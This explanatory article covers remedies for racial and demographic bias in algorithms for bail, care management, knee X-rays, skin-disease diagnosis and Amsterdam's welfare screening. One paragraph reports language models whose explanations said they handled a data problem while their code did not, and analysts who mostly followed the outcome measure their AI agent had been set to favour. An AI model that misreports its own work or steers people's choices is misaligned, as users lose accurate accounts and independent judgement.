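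This explains how an algorithm can reduce racial disparity and still discriminate, but not how its gap can be wider than the judges'. The wider gap depends on the release rule. The 2021 algorithm released everyone below a risk threshold. Based on the published release rates, if a city had followed it, about 61 per cent of the people jailed would have been Black, compared with 58 per cent under the judges. The two algorithms also had different targets, since the 2021 one predicted missed court dates and rearrests together. A court that wants the reduction in racial disparity that Kleinberg and colleagues describe would therefore have to design its release rule to produce it.

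### Removing the racial difference from each input

In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024 draft, published in 2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull traced the gap to its source and removed it. They used a simple linear score of a kind courts commonly adopt, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its 12 inputs included age group, type of charge and past convictions, but not race. Black defendants' scores averaged 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

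Leaving out race didn't prevent this because the inputs themselves differ. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, and the score counts a felony conviction as a sign of risk. Nearly all the inputs pushed in the same direction. The remedy has three steps:

1. For each input X, estimate the equation X = a + ΓG + ψY + error. G is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and Y is 1 for people who would commit misconduct and 0 for the rest. Γ is then the racial difference that remains among people with the same potential.
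2. Replace the input with X − ΓG, which removes that difference.
3. Fit the linear score again, using the adjusted inputs to predict misconduct.

The total discrimination in a linear score is the sum of each input's Γ multiplied by its weight. Once every Γ is zero, the total is zero whatever weights the developer chooses. Nobody observes Y for jailed defendants, but Γ depends only on averages, so the researchers can estimate Γ by the same extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone.

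The ψY term distinguishes this adjustment from making the inputs equal on average. In the data, 33.2 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had a felony conviction, a difference of 9.7 points. Part of that difference reflects the higher estimated misconduct rate among Black defendants (43.6 per cent against 34.6). If ψ were 0.2, an invented figure, the difference in misconduct would account for 0.2 × 9.0, or 1.8 points, and Γ would be the remaining 7.9 points. The adjustment would then change a Black defendant's felony entry from 1 to 0.921, or from 0 to −0.079. A developer who ignored misconduct would subtract all 9.7 points and overcorrect.

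This method needs each defendant's race when scoring, and it gives different scores to Black and white defendants with identical records. It is unclear whether American courts would allow that. Arnold and colleagues also tried constrained training, which leaves the inputs unchanged and chooses the most accurate weights for which the sum of Γ times weight is zero. If race is not an input, the developer needs it only while fitting the model. A third version subtracts the average gap from every Black defendant's finished score, which is crude but also works for non-linear models.

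All three versions eliminated the 2.5-point gap and had similar accuracy. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between the score and what the person would do) was 12.1 per cent lower for the version with adjusted inputs than for the conventional score. The researchers call this a rare "free lunch".

The accuracy gain came from correcting for selective labels, not from removing discrimination. That correction alone reduced the error by 12.5 per cent, without adjusting for the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs to remove discrimination then left the error about half a per cent higher than in the best model that still discriminated. This very small increase is the more useful figure for a developer who has already dealt with selective labels. The conventional score was also easy to improve on. Its error was 0.24, the same as if every defendant had been given a score of 39 per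 cent, roughly the average risk in the earlier paper (0.39 × 0.61 is about 0.24).

### How much depends on the assumptions

The extrapolation matters most, because no judge releases everyone. In the invented example, the most lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants and saw misconduct among 36 per cent of them, or about 32 people. All or none of the ten jailed defendants might have committed misconduct if released, so without assuming a trend we know only that the true rate is between 32 and 42 per cent. Arnold and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real judges. Based on those who release about 90 per cent of defendants, they found that the judges' racial gap must lie between 4 and 7 points. With the white misconduct rate unchanged, the Black rate would have to be 51.6 per cent instead of 43.6 for the gap to be zero.

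The estimates are also similar across different curves. The judges' gap is 5.4 points with either a straight line or a quadratic curve. In the working-paper version of the 2021 article, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated the algorithm's gap at 8.6 points with a straight line and 8.0 with a quadratic. The algorithm's gap is wider than the judges' in every version, although neither paper formally tests the difference.

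The extrapolated base rates imply that about 61 per cent of jailed white defendants and 67 per cent of jailed Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 27 and 33 per cent of those who were released. If that is right, judges were much better at choosing whom to jail than the inconsistency results suggest. On the same figures, the 2021 algorithm would have released about as many people who go on to commit misconduct as the judges did, roughly 22 out of every 100 defendants. This does not directly contradict the 25 per cent reduction simulated in the earlier study, because that reduction refers to missed court dates, while this count includes rearrests. Still, the size of the benefit probably depends a good deal on what one assumes jailed defendants would have done if released.

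Linearity matters mainly for the remedy. The discrimination does not depend on the type of model, since a simpler regression-based tool also had a gap of 6.7 points. But adjusting the inputs guarantees equal average scores only when the score is linear, and using a threshold to turn scores into decisions is a nonlinear step. With the conventional score and a threshold set to match the judges' release rate, the algorithm recommended release about 5 per cent less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential. Arnold and colleagues found that relatively modest gaps remained at various thresholds after the adjustment.

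The results are encouraging for places that don't assign judges at random. Estimating the adjustments from released defendants only, which ignores selective labels, left a score gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points that was not statistically significant. In the 2021 study, using released defendants alone also changed the measured gap by only 1.2 points. In New York, selective labels therefore reduced accuracy more than they distorted the measurement of discrimination, but judges in another city might choose whom to release differently.

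Misconduct is also a debatable standard. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only missed court dates, but the main estimates also count rearrests and treat a missed hearing as equal to a violent crime. Arnold and colleagues found a similar gap for the judges when counting only missed court dates, and a larger one, 6.8 points, when counting only arrests for violent crime. Rearrest has the weakness already seen in the COMPAS data. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants who reoffend, the true gap in release rates is wider than the estimate. Discrimination in housing, jobs or policing may also affect who misses court or reoffends, and the measure takes those differences as given.

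Someone who prefers Northpointe's standard of fairness could reject the measure. The estimates imply that among defendants the 2021 algorithm would release, 29 per cent of white and 31 per cent of Black defendants would commit misconduct. Among those it would jail, 55 and 70 per cent would do so if released. Black defendants were riskier in both groups, so by Northpointe's standard the algorithm was too lenient towards them, and releasing more of them to close the 7.9-point gap would make it even more lenient. The figure for jailed defendants is imprecise, and biased arrests may explain some of the difference. But if the base rates really differ, this is the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute.

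## Health risk scores and knee X-rays: changing what the system learns to predict

The bail researchers predicted missed court dates and rearrests, and tried to make the inputs or their weights fairer. Researchers in health care have tried changing the label, which is the outcome the system learns to predict. One American study replaced medical spending with illness, and another replaced radiologists' grades with patients' own reports of pain.

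### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum.

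At the hospital the researchers studied, the software scored primary care patients using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and costs. They also knew the software's inputs and the outcome it was trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely know about a commercial product.

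The software learned to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and race was not an input. Its scores matched later spending about equally well for Black and white patients, so it was fair by the kind of test Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. In the top 5 per cent of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The problem was the link between illness and spending. Black patients cost more than white patients on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. But among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. To see what follows, suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient:

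1. A white patient with three conditions costs $6,000, and so does a Black patient with four.
2. A perfect predictor of cost gives these two patients the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.
3. If the programme admits everyone who will cost at least $6,000, a white patient with three conditions gets a place. A Black patient with three conditions will cost $4,500 and does not.

More accurate predictions would not help, because the example already assumes perfect ones. The hospital's data showed the same pattern. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

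All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that Black patients may also receive less care because they distrust doctors or because doctors discriminate against them. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

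According to the paper's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure comes from a simulation and does not measure the effect of a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' health in the year the software was predicting, which a hospital would not know in advance.

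### The effect of a new label

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models without race, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest in data kept out of training. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
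|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The effect on accuracy depends on the outcome being measured. The top group's share of total spending fell by about a quarter, but its share of chronic illness rose by about 40 per cent. Its share of avoidable costs hardly changed, so a hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would lose very little. However, the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, and by that measure the change looks like a loss.

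The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. It found that, after adjusting for the score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This is a large effect for a change to one part of the system, but it was measured on existing records, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not report how many more Black patients the revised score would select.

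Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems use much more than cost to choose patients. New York's regulators asked the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

### What doctors did with the score

The hospital's enrolment provides a check on Optum's defence, because its doctors saw information from patients' records as well as the score. The hospital enrolled 1.3 per cent of patients, and the researchers compared them with the patients four other rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

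| Who gets a place | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors' extra information seems to have made little difference. The Black share of enrolled patients was statistically indistinguishable from that in a random draw of patients with the same scores, and the enrolled patients were no sicker. The doctors may not be responsible for all of this, since eligibility rules and differences between clinics also affected enrolment.

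The comparison gives only a partial human benchmark, because the doctors were using a biased score and nobody recorded whom they would have chosen without it. The model that predicted illness would have selected more Black patients, and sicker patients overall, than the doctors did with the score, but it might not do better than doctors working without the score.

### Knee pain and the radiologists' scale

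Unlike the care-management label, which came from bills, the standard label for knee X-rays was an expert judgement. Radiologists commonly use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade to rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease, from 0 to 4 on an X-ray. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, in which case psychological or social support could help. Or the grade might miss physical damage that physiotherapy or surgery could treat.

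There was some reason to suspect the grade. It dates from the 1950s, and the computer scientist Jure Leskovec told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that its developers had used a "not very diverse population". In 2021 Leskovec, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and two colleagues tested whether X-rays contained signs of pain that the grade missed. They had X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it, with each person's answers to a questionnaire that scores knee pain out of 100. They trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the image. (It also learned to predict radiologists' readings, to guide it towards medically relevant features.)

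The researchers then measured the gap in reported pain between Black patients and everyone else, using 1,295 people who were not in the network's training data. If a measure of severity captures the cause of the extra pain, adjusting for that measure should shrink the gap.

| Adjustment | Racial gap in pain (points) | Racial gap explained | Income gap explained | Education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
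| None | 10.6 | | | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network trained on pain reports | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. Its scores also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone and among other patients alone, which it could not have done just by recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. This suggests that much of the pain that the grade misses does come from the knee. More than half the gap remains unexplained, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. It also predicted individual pain only modestly well, accounting for 16 per cent of the variation between patients, compared with 10 per cent for the grade.

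The training data mattered as well as the label. Nearly a fifth of the patients were Black. The grade explained 9 per cent of the racial gap. When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much, or roughly 21 per cent. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much, or roughly 44 per cent. The new label helped even without Black patients in the training data, but most of the improvement depended on including them.

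A developer who trusted the radiologists' grades would have missed these findings. The researchers trained the same kind of network to reproduce the grades, and it did so closely, so it would have scored well for accuracy while missing whatever the grading scale misses. The network trained to predict pain would have failed the same test, because its scores, sorted into five levels, matched the radiologists' grades only 49 per cent of the time. St George's made a similar mistake when it judged its admissions program by how closely it agreed with the panel.

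The grade can also affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule under which knees with both severe pain and severe damage are considered for surgery. Using the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 per cent, without increasing the total number of knees rated severely damaged. The study did not follow patients through surgery, so it could not show whether those who newly qualified would benefit.

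### How to choose a label

Developers in other fields could follow much the same procedure as these two studies:

1. Write down what the decision is for, before looking at what the data contain. A care-management programme, for example, exists to help the patients who would gain most from extra care.
2. List the recorded outcomes that could stand in for that aim, such as total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions.
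3. Train a model on each, then compare people from different groups who receive the same score. The comparison should use evidence close to the real aim, and preferably not the label itself. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure readings for this.
4. Work out what all the candidates leave unmeasured.

A chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor will look healthier than they are. If Black patients have less access to care, a count of their diagnosed conditions probably understates their needs, though by less than the cost of their care does. Hospital admissions have a similar weakness. *Population Health Management and Risk Stratification* points out that models of this kind do not distinguish the risk of illness from the use of health care, which favours patients with better access and fuller records.

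Pain reports are subjective, and two people with the same damage may describe it differently. This matters less for the knee network than for a model that used the reports directly, because the network can only learn about pain that leaves some trace in an X-ray. A label that seems closer to the aim can also introduce a new inequality. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses models that choose people for lung cancer screening by how many years of life it would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model may rank them lower for reasons unrelated to how well screening works.

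Past treatment can mislead a model too. If extra care kept a very sick patient out of hospital, the records make that patient look low-risk. This is related to the selective labels problem in the bail data. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with this problem when asked to write code that predicts risk. Without guidance, none of the older models' health-care programs did, and only 2 per cent of the newer models' did. In 40 per cent of the newer models' health-care answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. Prompts that specified the target, the assumption and the method raised the success rate to 99 or 100 per cent.

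People tend to accept an AI agent's choice of label. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92 per cent of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their agent had been randomly assigned to favour. A developer who leaves the first two steps to an agent may therefore never consider the alternatives.

Better labels can also be hard to obtain. According to National Academies slides on the knee study, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' pain reports are much harder to find. Pierson's team used data from a publicly funded study that had already collected both. The care-management researchers had less trouble because the diagnoses were already in the hospital's records.

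### Whether the practice has spread

Some health systems now use scores that predict something other than cost. UCLA Health's model predicts preventable hospital admissions and emergency visits, according to UC Tech News' *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team Wins the Silver AI Impact Award*. The 2025 award recognised a redesign that let the model run monthly instead of quarterly, so it is not evidence that UCLA Health changed what the model predicts to make it fairer.

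UC Davis Health uses a similar label, and its experience suggests that avoiding cost as the label is not enough to prevent bias. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits. The health system had chosen this outcome in advance because it needed to reduce such visits. In data on 114,311 patients, the model still underestimated the risk for Black and Hispanic patients relative to white patients, and for people from disadvantaged areas. UC Davis Health reports that the team then looked for a selection threshold that would reduce the effect of these underestimates. A new threshold can bring more of these patients into the programme, but it leaves their scores too low.

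Cost labels are still in use. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) presents Norwegian models that predict high spending and proposes using them to guide preventive care. Public funding in Norway may weaken the link between income and spending, but people who are equally sick and equally entitled to care may still use different amounts of it.

Many hospitals could not easily change a label, because the vendor that supplies their model usually decides what it predicts. UC Davis Health cites a 2023 survey in which about 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models from their record-software supplier or another vendor, and adds that some lack the staff to build their own. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped in 2019 that the manufacturer would include a better label in a future version and that its competitors would follow. The examples from California show that other labels are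 practical in routine care, but not that the industry has moved away from predicting cost.

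## Skin-disease diagnosis: adding images of darker skin

The knee network explained much less of the racial gap in pain when its training data included no Black patients. Skin-disease software has a similar weakness. Developers train it to recognise cancers and other conditions from photographs, and most public collections show mainly light skin. One system's validation data included a single case with the darkest of six skin types, according to the review *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021). The obvious remedy is to add images of darker skin.

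### How a good average can hide a poor result

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 950 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and it gets 10 per cent of the light images and 40 per cent of the dark ones wrong. The average error weights each group by its share of the images:

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%

The developer can truthfully report that the classifier is right 88.5 per cent of the time. Training tends to preserve the gap, because it usually aims to reduce the average error. Cutting the error on light skin from 10 to 9 per cent lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points, but the error on dark skin would have to fall from 40 to 21 per cent to have the same effect. So if a pattern helps with one group and causes errors with the other, training will favour the larger group.

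Dark skin might also be harder to diagnose from a photograph, in which case more images would help less. But *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports that models trained on either end of the skin-tone scale may do worse at the other. In one of the exceptions, a model trained on the lightest skin recognised psoriasis in 75 per cent of images of the darkest skin, but in only 50 per cent of images of intermediate skin.

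### Classifiers and dermatologists on the same images

To measure the gap, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a collection called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). They searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had had a biopsy, so a laboratory had confirmed whether each lesion was malignant. They classified patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which divides skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (I and II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave them 207 images of dark skin, 48 of them malignant, and 208 of light skin, 49 of them malignant. Another 241 images showed intermediate skin types and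 were not matched.

The researchers tested three classifiers and three dermatologists, who saw only the photographs and decided by majority vote. The table uses AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | AUC in original tests | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Malignant lesions caught, light skin | Malignant lesions caught, dark skin |
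|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% |

All three classifiers performed far worse than in their original tests, even on light skin, and DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. HAM 10000 classified nearly every lesion as benign because its threshold, chosen on its original images, did not suit the new ones.

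The dermatologists caught more cancers than any classifier, but their gap between light and dark skin was 44 percentage points, about the same as DeepDerm's 46. (The 44-point gap comes from the article's table. The text gives the dermatologists' rates as 72 and 59 per cent, but the article's significance test fits only the table's figures.) Compared with the dermatologists, then, DeepDerm was less accurate for everyone but hardly more unequal. The dermatologists also suspected cancer more readily on light skin, wrongly calling 40 per cent of benign lesions malignant, compared with 21 per cent on dark skin. Their training may be partly responsible. *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* cites an analysis of dermatology textbooks in which only 4 to 18 per cent of images showed dark skin.

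Skin tone does not explain the whole gap, because the matching was imperfect. When the researchers couldn't find the same diagnosis on light skin, they used a similar one. As a result, 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin were common diseases, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Among common diseases alone, the AUC gap disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark) and for the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81), but remained for DeepDerm and HAM 10000. These estimates are rough because they include only 16 cancers on dark skin. The dermatologists still caught more of the common cancers on light skin (93 per cent) than on dark skin (62 per cent).

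### What the new images repaired

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000, meaning they continued training the finished models on new images. They used 60 per cent of DDI for training, 20 per cent to choose the best version and 20 per cent for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| AUC | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
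|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap closed, and accuracy on light skin also improved. Both models now roughly matched the dermatologists on light skin and outperformed them on dark skin. This is an impressive result from about 400 training images, but each test contained only about ten malignant lesions on dark skin. The training and test images also came from the same clinics, so the models could adapt to Stanford's cameras and mix of diseases as well as to darker skin. Fine-tuning on an equal number of images of light skin alone would help separate these effects.

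Changing the training method without adding images did not work. The researchers retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to reduce differences between groups, sampling equally from ten groups of existing images. One method concentrates on the group with the largest error, and the other two push the model to represent images from different groups in similar ways. The best of the three reached an AUC of 0.63 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the training images had no skin-tone labels, so the groups were based on image source and whether the lesion was malignant. The experiment therefore did not directly test the effect of training on more images of dark skin.

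### Doctors with and without AI help

A fairer classifier may not lead to fairer diagnoses if a doctor makes the final decision. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The 364 images showed 46 diseases, mostly rashes and similar conditions. The doctors gave up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI system's suggestion, which they could make their first diagnosis, add to their list or ignore. The system was right 47 per cent of the time, with similar accuracy on every skin tone. The researchers also tested an artificially improved version that was right 84 per cent of the time.

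The table covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors who passed a simple attention check and diagnosed at least ten images. "Dark" means skin types V and VI, and all other types count as light.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, without help | 27% | 14% |
| Gap between light and dark skin | 5 points | 3 points |
| Any of three diagnoses correct, without help | 38% | 19% |
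| Gap between light and dark skin | 3 points (not significant) | 4 points |
| First diagnosis correct with the ordinary system, eight main diseases | 36%, up from 27% | 22%, up from 13% |
| Effect of help on the gap | No significant change | 5 points wider |

About a third of the images showed dark skin. This implies that, without help, dermatologists' first diagnoses were correct for roughly 29 per cent of light-skin images and 24 per cent of dark-skin ones. For primary care doctors, the figures were roughly 15 and 12 per cent.

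The AI system did not clearly narrow the accuracy gap between light and dark skin for either type of doctor, and it widened the gap by five points for primary care doctors, even though the system itself was equally accurate across skin tones. Primary care doctors gained nine points on average, so they still improved by at least four points on dark skin. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether one cares more about accuracy for each group or the gap between them.

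Groh and colleagues suggest that the system prompts doctors to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Many diseases look different on dark skin. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on darker skin. Experience also seems to matter, since primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Training doctors may therefore be as useful as retraining the software.

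All these doctors worked from a single photograph, without the patient's history or a physical examination, so their accuracy in a clinic is probably higher. Newer models have come close to specialists on average. In a 2026 study reported in HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, the best model was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent for readers with more than ten years' experience and 68.2 per cent for those with less than three. These averages don't show how the model or the readers did on dark skin.

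### Ways to make a sample more representative

Collecting new images is the most direct way to show a model how diseases look on dark skin, but it is slow. Ten years of records at Stanford yielded only 48 malignant lesions on dark skin. Even a large dataset can cover very few people. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* has 4,879 images of only 64 patients, whom the centre recruited to balance the six skin types.

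To protect privacy, four dermatologists checked the DDI photographs for faces, tattoos and jewellery that might identify someone, and the team cropped some images further. Stanford's user agreement allows only non-commercial research, according to *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, so a company cannot train a product on the collection under those terms.

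Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) shows what collecting images with full consent involves. It is a non-medical collection for testing software that detects faces, recognises poses or answers questions about pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, nearly 45 per cent of them from Africa. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and their median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and number plates, then checked every picture by hand.

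Even this effort leaves many groups very small. When Xiang and colleagues divided the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin type together, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Many developers avoid these costs by taking pictures from the web without permission. But seven of the 27 older collections that the researchers compared with FHIBE have been withdrawn by their creators, apparently after criticism of such practices.

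Oversampling is much cheaper. In the earlier example, the developer could train the model on each of the 50 dark-skin images 19 times for every time it trains on each light-skin image. One point of error on dark skin would then matter as much as one point on light skin. Reweighting existing records works in much the same way. This can correct the incentive to neglect the smaller group, but the model still trains on only 50 different dark-skin images. If none of them shows melanoma, it learns nothing about melanoma on dark skin, and it may memorise the repeated images.

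Developers can add variety to training data with synthetic images, for example by asking an image generator for eczema on dark skin. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which generated images improved fairness in dermatology, chest X-rays and tissue slides. But generators also learn from existing photographs, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, warns that they can under-represent darker skin or produce images that are unreliable for diagnosis. A biopsy can't confirm the label on a synthetic image, so developers still need real images to check the result.

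A separate test set for each group can reveal a gap that the average hides, though it doesn't fix the gap. The main difficulty is the size of these test sets. If a classifier catches half of 48 malignant lesions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points either way. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a study in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, caught 100 per cent of melanomas on the lightest skin and 43 per cent on the darkest. The confidence intervals were 57 to 100 per cent and 16 to 75 per cent, respectively, so the true gap could be much smaller or even larger.

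### Whether balanced data is enough

Recent experiments suggest that balancing training images by skin tone does not guarantee equal performance. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from three skin-tone groups. Its AUC was 0.83 for the lightest skin, 0.86 for intermediate skin and 0.93 for the darkest. The gap was about as large as those in the DDI tests, but in the opposite direction.

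Shah and colleagues then trained a separate model for each group, using the same number of images for each. This reduced the gap from 0.10 to 0.06, mostly by raising the AUC for the lightest skin to 0.87, without lowering the AUC for any group. Using separate models requires knowing a patient's skin type at the time of diagnosis, and the Fitzpatrick scale is a crude guide, since it measures sensitivity to sunlight and makes finer distinctions among lighter skin than darker. The study was also small, with 165 training images per model and 50 test images per group. Many of its images came from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) found quality problems in that collection, such as duplicates and wrong labels.

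Raumanns and colleagues tested balance more systematically for sex and age. They drew training sets with chosen proportions of each group from 35,884 images and tested the resulting models on balanced data. Differences in performance between men and women came mainly from unequal numbers in the training data, but the models did best on younger patients whatever the mix of ages. Balancing the training data can remove a gap caused by unequal numbers, but it may leave one caused by something else, such as lesions that are harder to tell apart on older skin.

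Clinics whose patients have darker skin may also see different diseases, which makes it hard to tell whether skin tone or disease explains a model's errors. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two. They took a model trained on images of skin cancer and similar growths, kept its image-processing layers fixed, and fitted a simple classifier on top. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each category) was 62 per cent on familiar diseases. On a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other unfamiliar conditions, it was 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing among the seven categories. On DDI, the differences between skin tones were 10 to 18 points across four models, and no tone was consistently worst.

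The comparison probably understates how much skin tone matters. The DDI task had two possible answers, and each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. Still, the drop on unfamiliar diseases is large, and a model can recover some of it with little extra data. For two models already trained on a wide range of skin conditions, about ten labelled examples per category were enough to match or beat the results from the full training set. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) similarly reports that adjusting a model to the expected mix of conditions let it match dermatologists' accuracy on images from a new source. A clinic that mainly treats eczema and infections would therefore gain little from a model trained on more photographs of skin cancer, even if all of them showed dark skin.

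## Welfare checks in Amsterdam: reweighting the training data

Skin-disease models do badly on conditions that rarely appear in their training data. Amsterdam had a related problem with Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications. The city used past records to correct the system's bias, but the correction did not last when staff screened new applicants with it.

### What Smart Check was for

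In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

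In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. It had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had recently used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

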